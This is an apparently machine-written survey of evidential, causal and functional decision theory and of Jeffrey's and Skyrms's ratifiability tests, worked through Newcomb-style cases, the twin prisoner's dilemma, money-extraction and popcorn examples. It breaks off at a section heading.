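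### Dominance and the well-informed friend

The main argument for CDT is that two-boxing and defecting are dominant options. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, states that this argument requires the agent's choice to make no difference to the facts that settle her payoff. Causal theorists hold that it makes none, since she can affect neither the contents of the box nor her twin's choice.

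To make the argument more vivid, suppose a friend can see inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up as rich as possible. She will recommend taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the agent knows this without asking. It seems perverse to reject advice that a better-informed friend is certain to give.

Evidentialists reply that an option can be better in every state and still have the lower average, if different states are likely given each option. Everyone accepts this when the act influences the state, as with the student who decided that studying was a waste whether or not she passed. Evidentialists say it also holds when the act is evidence about the state without influencing it. The friend's advice suits someone who knows what is in the box, and EDT gives such a person the same advice. An agent who doesn't know, and who plans to follow the advice, should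 expect the friend to be looking at an empty box.

A causal theorist can answer that the box would be just as empty if the agent ignored the friend. That is true on the causal reading of "would", but the two sides disagree about which reading to use. The friend's advice is odder when the other player is an exact copy of the agent. If the friend has seen the copy cooperate, she knows that the agent will cooperate too, so when she recommends defecting, she describes a gain that she knows the agent will not get.

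### Acts that are only bad news

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion takes the place of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer, and EDT again seems to advise against smoking merely because it would be bad news. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, replaces cigarettes with cats, because readers who know that smoking causes cancer find it hard to suppose otherwise. Toxoplasmosis is an infection that cats carry, and in the example it makes people fonder of cats. Let s be the pleasure of adoring cats and B the harm of the infection's symptoms. Then

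V(adore) = s − P(symptoms | adore) × B

V(don't) = −P(symptoms | don't) × B

and EDT favours adoring cats only if s/B exceeds the difference between the two probabilities. If the pleasure is worth 1, the harm is 100 and the probabilities are 20% and 10%, adoring cats has a value of −19 and abstaining −10. EDT abstains, although abstaining prevents nothing. CDT gives the symptoms the same probability either way, so it always takes the pleasure.

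The tickle defence removes many such cases. If an agent notices her fondness for cats, that fondness is already evidence of the bad outcome, and her choice adds no more. Another reply is that a correlation in the population need not hold for the agent who is deciding. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT at book length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), imagines someone who wakes up when all the clocks have stopped. People who run to work tend to be late already, but that gives this person no reason to walk. Most of them run because they know they are late, and this person doesn't know the time.

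The correlation is also hard to maintain among people who reason about it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which rejects EDT, admits that if everyone followed its reasoning and petted the cat, petting would no longer be a sign of infection. The same would be true if everyone followed EDT and left the cat alone.

EDT still gives the unwelcome answer if the infection alters how the agent decides in a way she can't detect, for example by changing the utilities she acts on without her knowing what they are. This problem is narrower than the original example suggested. Wolfgang Schwarz favours CDT, but in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) he accepts Ahmed and Price's argument that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual.

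### Paying for better news

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, since other theories also recommend taking one box without judging acts by the news they bring. They offer a new case instead.

Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He first spends two rounds in a cell with a lamp. In each round, if the coin landed heads, the lamp flashes green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the lamp so that any later flash is red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. He is certain that he decides the same way every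 time he sees red. He now sees a red flash and doesn't know which round it is.

Imagine 200 people in John's position, half with heads and half with tails. If none of them pays, the tails group sees 180 red flashes over the two rounds and the heads group sees 20, so 90% of red flashes go to people who face torture. If everyone who sees red pays, each group sees nine more red flashes, for totals of 189 and 29. The share falls to 86.7%, but the kidnappers torture 100 people in both cases.

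For John, the probability of torture is 0.9 given that he doesn't pay and about 0.867 given that he does. Under EDT he should pay, because he values even a small drop in that probability more than a dollar. The payment only creates false alarms, which make each alarm weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it to a company that warns its customers of migraines a day ahead and, for an extra fee, also sends warnings at random. An agent who follows EDT would not buy the random warnings but would welcome the news of having bought them in the past. John pays now because paying is evidence that he may have paid before.

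The case requires only that John knows he is consistent, not that there is an uncanny predictor. The tickle defence doesn't help, because what matters is what John actually does in the other round. The memory loss isn't essential, since Isaacs and Levinstein mention a version with twins who are sure they will choose alike. That version is very close to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

One could resist the argument by denying that "I am seeing red now" gives John more evidence than "I see red at least once". The probability of torture would then be about 0.84 whether or not he pays, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein note that most philosophers who work on such evidence reject this view. They also avoid the objection by making one flash bright and the other dim at random, so that no two flashes look the same. They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly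 change EDT's verdict, but they are sceptical of such requirements, which sometimes rule out every option.

An evidentialist could also attribute John's mistake to when he chooses. Before the first flash, EDT would reject a plan to pay, because the plan costs money and leaves the chance of torture at one half. John goes wrong only when he decides after seeing red, unsure which round he is in. Some Dutch books against EDT, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, depend on the same sort of uncertainty. This is a reason to have EDT choose plans instead of acts, but it doesn't defend EDT as it stands.

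EDT has a similar fault in a case about termites. The owner of an apartment building gets a letter from someone known to be truthful and good at predicting people. The letter asks for $1,000 and says that either the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, or the sender predicted that the owner would pay, but not both. Paying is then strong evidence that the building has no termites, so EDT recommends it. But whether the owner would pay affects only when a letter arrives, not whether there are termites. An owner who would pay gets letters when the building is sound, and an owner who would refuse gets them when it is infested. Owners who pay therefore have termites just as often as owners who refuse, and lose $1,000 with each letter.

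### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers leave far richer on average than two-boxers, and everybody can see this in advance. Evidentialists therefore question whether two-boxing is rational.

Causal theorists reply that one-boxers were luckier in the situations they faced. As Isaacs and Levinstein put the reply, the comparison uses the wrong groups. Among people whose opaque box contains a million, those who take both boxes do better, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty. In a passage that Price quotes, Lewis described one-boxers as "richly pre-rewarded" and concluded that the argument ends in a standoff. Schwarz similarly prefers to ask which theory gets better results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it.

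Some causal theorists argue that any theory looks bad if the world rewards people for holding another one. This is a weak reply to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor rewards people for their choice, whatever theory they hold. A causal theorist who took one box out of superstition would be as likely to find the million as any other one-boxer. Whether one-boxers' larger winnings show that one-boxing is rational depends on whether an agent about to choose should expect the average result of people who choose as she does, or should compare only people who faced boxes with the same contents.

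The argument from average returns doesn't always favour EDT. In John's case, payers face torture as often as non-payers and have less money. An evidentialist who thinks that foreseeable average returns show which choice is rational has to explain why those returns don't count in this case.

Price argues that Lewis was committed to acting on evidence of the disputed kind. Suppose a winning bet on heads pays $100 and a winning bet on tails pays $50. The coin is fair, but a supernatural informant tells the agent that it lands tails 99% of the time when he bets. Betting on heads is then worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis held elsewhere that someone with foreknowledge of a chance event should rely on it instead of on the known chances, so on his own view the agent should bet on tails.

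If the agent can also decline to bet, she learns from the informant only that tails is likely *if* she bets. CDT does not use probabilities that depend on the act, so it returns to a probability of one half for each outcome, which makes a bet on heads worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Adding an option that nobody would want therefore reverses CDT's advice. Lewis had exempted cases of foreknowledge from his theory, but Price objects that this gives up some of the cases in which the conflict with EDT matters most.

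Price proposes tying the notion of a cause to the probabilities that should guide a deliberating agent. If one-boxing is good evidence of the million from her point of view, then either it counts as a cause of the million or causal beliefs are no longer a reliable guide to choice, and she takes one box either way. In more realistic examples, such as the medical ones, he sides with the causal theorists. This reconciles evidential and causal decision theory, but only by allowing a cause to come after its effect, which many causal theorists will be unwilling to accept.

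### Exact copies and bets on the past

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards a deterministic copy as the clearest case against causal decision theory. Two identical programs run in distant rooms on identical inputs, and each cares only about its own payoff. Each room has a whiteboard, and whatever one program writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, although no signal could travel between them in time. Carlsmith concludes that such an agent has a kind of noncausal control over the other room.

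Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma is initially 99% sure that its copy will defect. CDT then values cooperation at 0.03 and defection at 1.04. But the agent knows that it will get 3 if it cooperates, so Carlsmith asks why it should base its choice on the 0.03 figure.

One objection is that determinism rules out too much. If the program is going to defect, mutual cooperation is as impossible as a mismatch, and the agent has no more reason to consider one than the other. But the agent knows before it decides that a mismatch won't happen, whereas it can rule out mutual cooperation only by deciding to defect. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that defecting has the higher payoff whatever the copy does. The argument stops there, though the theorist has to recommend defecting by appeal to payoffs that the agent is certain nobody will get.

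Ahmed makes the same point without a copy. In his example, an agent who believes in determinism must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Take Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

Bet 1 pays more in both columns, and she can't influence the past, so CDT recommends it. But by taking Bet 1 she shows that P is false, and she loses 1. If she had taken Bet 2, P would have been true and she would have won 1, so EDT recommends Bet 2. A causal theorist might evaluate each act only alongside pasts that lead to it. But for an agent certain of determinism, this means weighing the past by the evidence the act provides, as EDT does.

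Another of Ahmed's cases comes from quantum physics. A source sends signals to two receivers, each of which has three settings and displays yes or no. The receivers always agree when they are on the same setting, and agree a quarter of the time when they are on different settings. The agent picks two different settings and bets either that the readings will agree, which pays 2, or that they will differ, which pays 1. Betting on agreement earns 0.5 on average and betting on a difference earns 0.75, so EDT recommends betting on a difference.

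Ahmed argues that CDT endorses a bet on agreement. If nothing at one receiver influences the other, and the settings don't influence the signals, then a state must contain an answer for each of the three settings. The receivers must share those answers, or they would sometimes differ on the same setting. Among three yes-or-no answers, at least two are always the same. The probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of settings therefore add up to at least 1, so the best bet on agreement has a U at least as high as the best bet on a difference. This remains true however often the agent loses, as long as it keeps the same assumptions. A causal theorist can reject those assumptions and allow some influence between the receivers, so the case challenges CDT only when combined with a particular view of quantum physics.

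### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem fails to get rich but doesn't lose anything. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which an agent that follows causal decision theory gives away money it could have kept.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding the money. Buying a box therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so a buyer who follows EDT declines.

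CDT uses the probability that a box is full before taking the purchase into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

P(first box is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(second box is full) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a U of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a buyer who follows CDT will buy it. After paying, he will judge that the box is probably empty.

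The seller needs very little skill at prediction. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box instead of $3. Under CDT, one of the boxes still has an expected gain of at least 5 cents, but the buyer loses about 5 cents on average.

In a second version, the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer, who follows CDT, can't bind himself to decline the boxes, and he knows that he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

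Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several defences. A causal theorist might say that nobody can predict a proper CDT agent. Yet people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Over about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against humans, one online program won 61% more than it lost. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly by running a copy. The buyer could toss a coin, but CDT never strictly prefers this, and a seller who can see the toss could respond by emptying both boxes.

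He might instead defend the cancellation fee by pointing out that EDT also changes its advice over time. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before it sees inside, but afterwards it takes both boxes. That agent, however, has learned what the boxes contain. Nothing changes between the seller's two offers except that a future choice becomes a present one.

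Other defences amend CDT. Following the plan CDT would have chosen in advance avoids the cancellation fee, but it makes no difference to the original offer, which involves only one decision. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help a predictable buyer, because none of his three options is ratifiable. The most promising amendment lets the buyer hold several probability distributions at once, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys nothing.

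That amended theory still respects dominance, so it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting against a copy. The money-extraction case is therefore a serious problem for orthodox CDT, but it doesn't prove that one should cooperate with a twin. Schwarz goes further and says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad verdict.

### Functional decision theory

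The objections to EDT involve news about things the agent's reasoning could not affect, such as a coin or termites, while the objections to CDT mostly involve someone who copies or predicts that reasoning. Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to treat these two kinds of case differently. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) tells an agent to regard its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in a philosophy journal. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the online rationalist community take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

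In an account of a forerunner of FDT, Altair explains the underlying idea with two calculating machines. Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers, who have had no contact, each build a device that multiplies and use it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Someone who has inspected both devices and knows they work, but hasn't done the calculation, should be certain that they will show the same digits. No physical event links the two results, so Altair adds the product itself to the causal diagram as an unknown quantity, with arrows to both displays. FDT does the same with the agent's decision function, drawing arrows from it to the agent's act, its copy's act and any accurate prediction.

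Isaacs and Levinstein observe that FDT can use CDT's formula for U with a different division of the world, in which the states include only what doesn't depend on the output of the decision function. The copy's act depends on that output, so it is no longer part of the state, and an FDT agent cooperates. The coin in John's case doesn't depend on it, so an FDT agent refuses to pay. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes FDT as a middle ground, on the view that when an agent considers an option, EDT changes too much of the agent's picture of the world and CDT changes too little.

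| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Exact copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Seller of two boxes | decline | buy | decline |
| Cat, with no tickle | abstain | pet | pet |
| John's red light | pay | keep the $1 | keep the $1 |
| Termite letter | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Driver in the desert | refuse | refuse | pay |

The last row is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who reads faces well will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller is going to pay $1,000 on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller is safe and only loses by paying, so a traveller who follows EDT or CDT would not pay, and the driver leaves them behind. A traveller who follows FDT pays because the driver's prediction depended on what the traveller's decision function would output in town.

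Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, finds such advice absurd. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin someone who refuses to pay $1, and the victim will never face blackmail again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, even though this person is already being blackmailed. Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, his father would probably have had none and the man would not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable. Whether FDT's followers do better overall depends on whether one counts only the problems they face or also the problems they avoid.

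Schwarz's more basic objection is that the theory's central question has no clear meaning. If the function outputs "defect", then supposing that it outputs "cooperate" is supposing a mathematical falsehood, like 7 + 5 = 13. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that the copy cooperates and that it defects. A theory of such suppositions would also have to specify what stays the same. Schwarz asks whether the function's outputs for other problems should stay fixed when one imagines a different output for this one, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say.

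Arbital accepts that nobody has a general procedure for working out what would follow if an agent's decision function had a different output, and replies that philosophers often take CDT's own "what if" for granted too. The reply has some force, but people have far more practice imagining a different act than a different mathematical fact. An agent that hasn't finished deciding can be uncertain about its function's output, just as one can be uncertain about an unfinished multiplication, so it can *condition* on that output. But conditioning isn't enough for FDT, because an owner who reads the termite letter and conditions on the output "pay" gets the same good news as before. FDT has to change the output while holding the termites fixed, so it needs a rule for which other facts change too.

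The rule seems obvious when two machines run the same program on the same input, but much less so when one program differs from the other by a few lines, or usually reaches the same answers by a different method. According to Arbital, the forerunner's diagrams probably cannot handle anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. An agent using EDT does not have to settle the question, because it needs only the probability that the other player will match each choice.

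## What does it mean for a decision to be ratifiable?

Functional decision theory replaces EDT's conditional probabilities with a new kind of supposition. Richard Jeffrey had earlier tried a smaller change, which kept the conditional probabilities and added a test that options must pass. He agreed with causal theorists that one should take both boxes and defect against a like-minded prisoner. But according to James Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he valued his theory largely because it did without causal notions, so he wanted to reach these answers without the causal formula. The second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) presents his solution under the heading "Ratifiability", with the maxim "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

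### Deciding and doing

Jeffrey distinguished an agent's final decision from the act that carries it out. An agent almost always does what they finally decided to do, but an accident can prevent it, as when a prisoner who has decided to keep quiet confesses because somebody has drugged him. A change of mind doesn't count as an accident, because the decision in question is the final one.

Write dA for the final decision to do A. For each option B, the agent calculates

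V(B | dA) = Σ P(K | B and dA) × u(B, K)

which is how good the news would be that she had done B, given that she had decided on A. In Jeffrey's sense, A is ratifiable if V(A | dA) is at least as high as V(B | dA) for every option B. The agent discards every option that fails and then picks the one with the highest expected value from the rest.

Jeffrey had to separate the decision from the act because nobody takes only one box and also takes both, so the probability of the million given both acts is undefined. If the agent supposes only that she has *decided* to take one box, there is still a small chance that she will take both by accident, and she can ask how likely the million would be in that case.

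In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor correctly foresees 99% of decisions of either kind, and that a slip between deciding and acting gives no further evidence about the prediction. If the agent has decided to take one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.99 whatever she then does. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, the probability is 0.01. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

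The same reasoning applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma. If an exact copy always reaches the same decision as the agent, and accidents to one player reveal nothing about the other, the values are:

| Supposing the agent has decided to | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| defect | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation fails Jeffrey's test because 5 is greater than 3 in the first row, and defection passes because 1 is greater than 0 in the second. The agent's choice is excellent evidence about the copy's choice, so the figures in the first row are much higher than those in the second. EDT recommends cooperation because it compares the 3 in the first row with the 1 in the second. Jeffrey's test compares only figures in the same row, so this evidence no longer counts in favour of cooperating.

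Both results require the decision to screen off the act from the state. Jeffrey made this explicit for the prisoners when he required each to regard his own performance as irrelevant to predicting the other's, whatever he supposes about his own decision. The ratifiability test does not change what EDT recommends in ordinary problems, where the choice gives no evidence about the state.

### Skyrms's definition

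Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, complained that Jeffrey had never defined the idea precisely, and offered a definition that leaves decisions out. It uses the causal expected value of an option B on the supposition that the agent does A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

The probabilities come from A and the payoffs come from B. The agent imagines learning that she will do A, revises her beliefs about the states, and asks how well B would do if those beliefs were right. She doesn't have to imagine doing both, because A serves only as evidence and B only as the source of the payoffs. On this definition, A is ratifiable if

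U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every option B.

Replacing B with A in the formula for U(B | A) gives

U(A | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

and the right-hand side is V(A). The option under test therefore gets the value that EDT gives it. Its rivals do not, because V(B) weighs the states by their probabilities given B, while U(B | A) keeps the probabilities given A. This is how an option can have the highest V and still fail.

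The difference from EDT and CDT is easiest to see with a copy that is less than perfect. If the match probability is 0.9, the values of U(B | A) are:

| Supposing the agent will | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| defect | 0.3 | 1.4 |

EDT compares 2.7 with 1.4 and cooperates. To test cooperation for ratifiability, the agent compares 2.7 with 4.6, and to test defection, she compares 1.4 with 0.3. CDT averages each column, weighting the rows by how likely the agent thinks she is to do each act:

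U(B) = Σ P(A) × U(B | A)

where the sum runs over the options A. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she will cooperate, cooperating has a U of 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.74 and defecting has a U of 3.32.

An option that has a better outcome in every state also has the higher value in every row, so it is the only ratifiable option, no matter how accurate the predictor or the copy is. That is why the test gives the same answer as CDT in both Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, and why we can learn little from these cases about how ratifiability differs from CDT.

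In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) discusses a case from Ellery Eells and William Harper in which the two do differ. An agent has three options, here called X, Y and Z, and a nearly perfect predictor has forecast only whether she will choose Z.

| | Forecast: Z | Forecast: not Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

EDT favours Z, since choosing it almost guarantees 4, while Y almost guarantees 3 and X almost guarantees 1. But if she is going to choose Z, the forecast was almost certainly Z, and X would pay 5. If she is going to choose X, the forecast was almost certainly not Z, and Y would pay 3. So only Y is ratifiable. CDT's advice depends on her current beliefs. If she puts the probability of a Z forecast at 0.6, the values of U are 3.4 for X, 2.4 for Y and 3.2 for Z, so CDT favours X.

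Eells and Harper thought Y the correct choice and concluded that CDT needs an extra principle. Armendt disagreed. He thought that an agent with those beliefs should choose X, and that a ratifiable option is merely one she would still be happy with after choosing it. If she learns something about the forecast by watching herself deliberate, she should use it, but she can do that by applying CDT to her new beliefs.

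### Ratifiable up to the moment of choice

Skyrms proved a theorem that bears on this disagreement. In his setup, deliberation runs from time 0 to time 1, when the agent becomes certain that she will do some act A. Her probabilities for the states given each act may change during deliberation, but only continuously. If A remains ratifiable throughout some final stretch of deliberation, however short, then A has the highest causal expected value at time 1.

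The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that at time 1 some other option B has a higher U than A. The agent is by then certain of A, so supposing A tells her nothing new, and U(X) equals U(X | A) for every option X. (In the formula that averages the columns, the row for A now has all the weight.) So U(B | A) exceeds U(A | A) at time 1. The gap between the two depends continuously on the probabilities of the states given A, so B must already have led shortly before time 1. If B leads by 2 at time 1, for example, it must have led by at least 1 shortly before. But then A was not ratifiable during that time, which contradicts the assumption.

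In the three-option case, an agent who settles on Y becomes nearly certain that the forecast was "not Z". Y then has the highest U, about 3, so CDT recommends it as she chooses it. If she settles on X, she comes to the same belief about the forecast, but X has the lowest U. Eells and Harper can therefore say that Y is the only option CDT still recommends once the agent has settled on it. Armendt can reply that the theorem evaluates an act using the beliefs the agent has once she is certain of it, while she must choose using the beliefs she has beforehand. The theorem doesn't establish which beliefs should count, and it doesn't guarantee that an option that is ratifiable at the start will stay ratifiable.

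It also doesn't show that EDT and CDT agree by the time the agent acts, as some defenders of EDT had hoped. Skyrms proved a second theorem against this claim, using a "nice demon" that predicts the agent's choice and rewards her only if the prediction is right. She gets 1 for a correctly predicted first act and 2 for a correctly predicted second act. She is certain that the demon is right, and is initially 90% sure that it predicted the first act.

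V is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and deliberation can't change these values because the agent gives a wrong prediction a probability of zero. If she expected to raise that probability later, somebody could buy a bet on a wrong prediction from her for nothing and sell it back to her at a profit. U starts at 0.9 for the first act and 0.2 for the second. If she settles on the first act, these become 1 and 0. CDT then favours the first act by a wider margin, while EDT favours the second throughout.

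This case is awkward for a causal theorist, since the agent gets 1 although she was certain that the second act would bring her 2. Both acts are ratifiable, so she cannot use the test to choose between them.

### Van Fraassen's objection

Jeffrey's version of the test treats the decision as separate from the act, so it depends on what causes the accidents that keep an agent from acting as it decided. In van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, these accidents tend to strike both players alike, so a player's decision no longer screens off its act from the other player's act.

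In the extreme case, either both players slip or neither does. An agent that has decided to cooperate gets 3 if it does so and 1 if it defects by accident, because its copy then defects too, so cooperation is ratifiable. An agent that has decided to defect gets 1 if it does so but would get 3 if it cooperated by accident, because its copy would too, so defection is not ratifiable. Van Fraassen's variant thus reverses the verdict of Jeffrey's test, although the payoffs are unchanged and neither player can influence the other. Jeffrey still thought defection was the right choice, so he considered the variant a counterexample to his test.

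The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Let s be the probability that the copy slips given that the agent does, and let slips be so rare that a player who hasn't slipped can ignore the chance that the other has. Then

V(defect | decided to cooperate) = 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

V(cooperate | decided to defect) = 3s

Cooperation is ratifiable if 5 − 4s is at most 3, which means s must be at least 1/2. Defection is ratifiable if 3s is at most 1, which means s must be at most 1/3. If s is between 1/3 and 1/2, neither option is ratifiable.

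The result of Jeffrey's test here depends on what share of slips coincide, not on how often slips happen. Two machines might each fail to carry out their decisions once in a million runs. If more than half of one machine's failures coincide with failures of the other, the test permits only cooperation, and if fewer than a third do, it permits only defection. Yet these failures have almost no effect on what either machine should expect to earn from its decision. An evidentialist who wants to cooperate with copies should be wary of this result, because it bases cooperation on shared malfunctions rather than on the fact that the copies reason alike.

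Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended EDT by restricting which slips a rational agent can expect. Armendt calls their requirement "symmetric fallibility". In one form, it requires that, whichever state obtains, the agent is as likely to choose A and slip into B as to choose B and slip into A. If the metatickle argument is right that the agent's choice is uninformative about the state, this would make the act uninformative too. Van Fraassen's variant violates the requirement because, given that the other player defects, an agent is more likely to have slipped into defecting than into cooperating.

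Eells and Sober argued that decision theory is inappropriate for an agent who thinks that some outside factor will make his act match the state however he deliberates. They added that where EDT goes wrong because of asymmetric slips, the problem is to that extent unsuitable for decision theory. Armendt accepted the first point but not the second. Slips can be strongly correlated without making any act inevitable, and he saw no reason to stop applying decision theory to an agent who still controls what he does. The example of the machines that fail once in a million runs supports his view, since their decisions determine what they do in every other run.

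Skyrms's definition avoids the objection because it calculates U(defect | cooperate) using the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent cooperates, not given that the agent decides to cooperate and then defects. For an exact copy, this utility is 5 whether or not the two players' slips are correlated. William Harper and Paul Weirich also defined ratifiability by supposing that the agent performs the option. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), Joyce still supposed that the agent has decided on the option, but he made the decision irrevocable and compared options by their causal expected value.

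### Popcorn again

Sobel found van Fraassen's variant far-fetched and thought his own popcorn case was a better objection to Jeffrey's test. In that case, the man in the cinema is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, but he is also nearly sure that he will go for some only if the hidden signal prompts him to.

If he has decided to go, he should be nearly sure that there is popcorn. He might still fail to get there, perhaps because of a stroke, but that would not be evidence about the popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable. If he has decided to stay but finds himself going anyway, the signal has probably overpowered his decision, which means that there is popcorn. Once he has decided to stay, learning that he was going would therefore be very good news, so staying is not ratifiable. By Jeffrey's test, he should go to the lobby, although he is nearly sure that he will find nothing there.

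Both options are ratifiable on Skyrms's definition. If he supposes that he will stay, he expects no popcorn, so going would be a wasted trip. Skyrms's definition therefore doesn't wrongly rule out staying, but it doesn't favor staying either. That would require comparing the two options on his present beliefs, as CDT does.

### Jeffrey's retreat

According to Sobel, Jeffrey still thought in 1981 that ratifiability solved Newcomb-like problems, but no longer did when he finished the 1983 edition. Jeffrey wrote there that the test gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases, but "alas! not all", a phrase Sobel took for a last-minute insertion. In a later text, *Decision*, Jeffrey noted that the criterion "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he held that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem.

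Causal theorists found more use for ratifiability. According to Schwarz, adding a ratifiability requirement to CDT was a popular response in the early 1980s to cases in which a choice is evidence about how well it will turn out. Causal theorists didn't need the requirement to get the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, because CDT already gave it.

In 2007 Joyce argued that the worries that made Jeffrey give up on ratifiability were not compelling, but also that a valid argument from ratifiability to two-boxing already presupposes causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that the motivation for the ratifiability test appeals to causal relations, so even a version that always gave the right advice would not be purely evidential.

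### Where causation enters

Skyrms's definition shows that U(B | A) depends on how one divides the possibilities into columns. V is the same for every division, as long as each value is calculated correctly. In the case of an exact copy, for example, the columns could instead be "the copy does the same as I do" and "the copy does the opposite".

| | Same | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
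| Defect | 1 | 5 |

Given either decision, "same" is certain. With that column held fixed, cooperating would bring 3 and defecting would bring 1, so cooperation is ratifiable and defection is not. V is still 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, but the verdict on ratifiability has reversed.

One could object that these columns aren't states, because whether the copy does the same as the agent depends on what the agent does. The objection is correct, but it relies on a causal judgement. An evidentialist who refuses to make that judgement has no reason to prefer the columns that count against cooperation to those that support it. Skyrms drew the related conclusion that someone who has already identified the right acts and states can find the best option more simply by maximising U. He thought ratifiability mattered more for what we might learn from it about deliberation, self-knowledge and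 games than as a repair to Jeffrey's theory.

Jeffrey's version, which separates the decision from the act, mentions no causes, and Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, showed that the same formal structure can be obtained more directly from beliefs about what would happen if one acted differently. It is hard to see why anyone would adopt the test without caring about such counterfactuals. An agent that has decided to cooperate with a copy expects to get 3. The test counts against that decision because an accidental defection would bring 5, but the agent can't choose to have an accident. It can only choose its decision, and deciding to cooperate brings 3 while deciding to defect brings 1.

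The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a separate reason for comparing decisions with decisions. Driving along a flooded road may be the fastest way home, but deciding to do it may still be a bad decision, because the water could swamp the car before it gets through. The value of a decision depends partly on whether the agent will manage to carry it out, so the value of the completed act is a poor guide to the decision's value. If one compares decisions by V, however, the correlation between the copies' decisions counts in full, and EDT again recommends cooperation.

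An evidentialist who adopts Skyrms's form of the test avoids some embarrassing advice. Paying the sender of the termite letter fails the test, because an owner who supposes that he will pay should expect a sound building and would do better to keep his $1,000. John's payment to rig the lamp also fails, as does leaving the cat alone, since petting it does not cause the infection. But cooperating with a copy fails for the same reason, because another option would do better if the state stayed as it is. To refuse the letter's demand and still cooperate with a copy, an evidentialist would need a principle that treats the copy's choice differently from the termites, although the agent can causally affect neither.

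## What should an agent do when no option, or more than one, is ratifiable?

In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, one option dominates, so it alone is ratifiable. When no option dominates, there may be no ratifiable option, or several. Sometimes the only ratifiable option is much worse than the others. Anyone who relies on ratifiability, whether to repair EDT or to supplement CDT, needs a further rule for such cases. Philosophers have proposed several rules, nearly all of which still recommend defecting against a copy of oneself.

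### When every option fails

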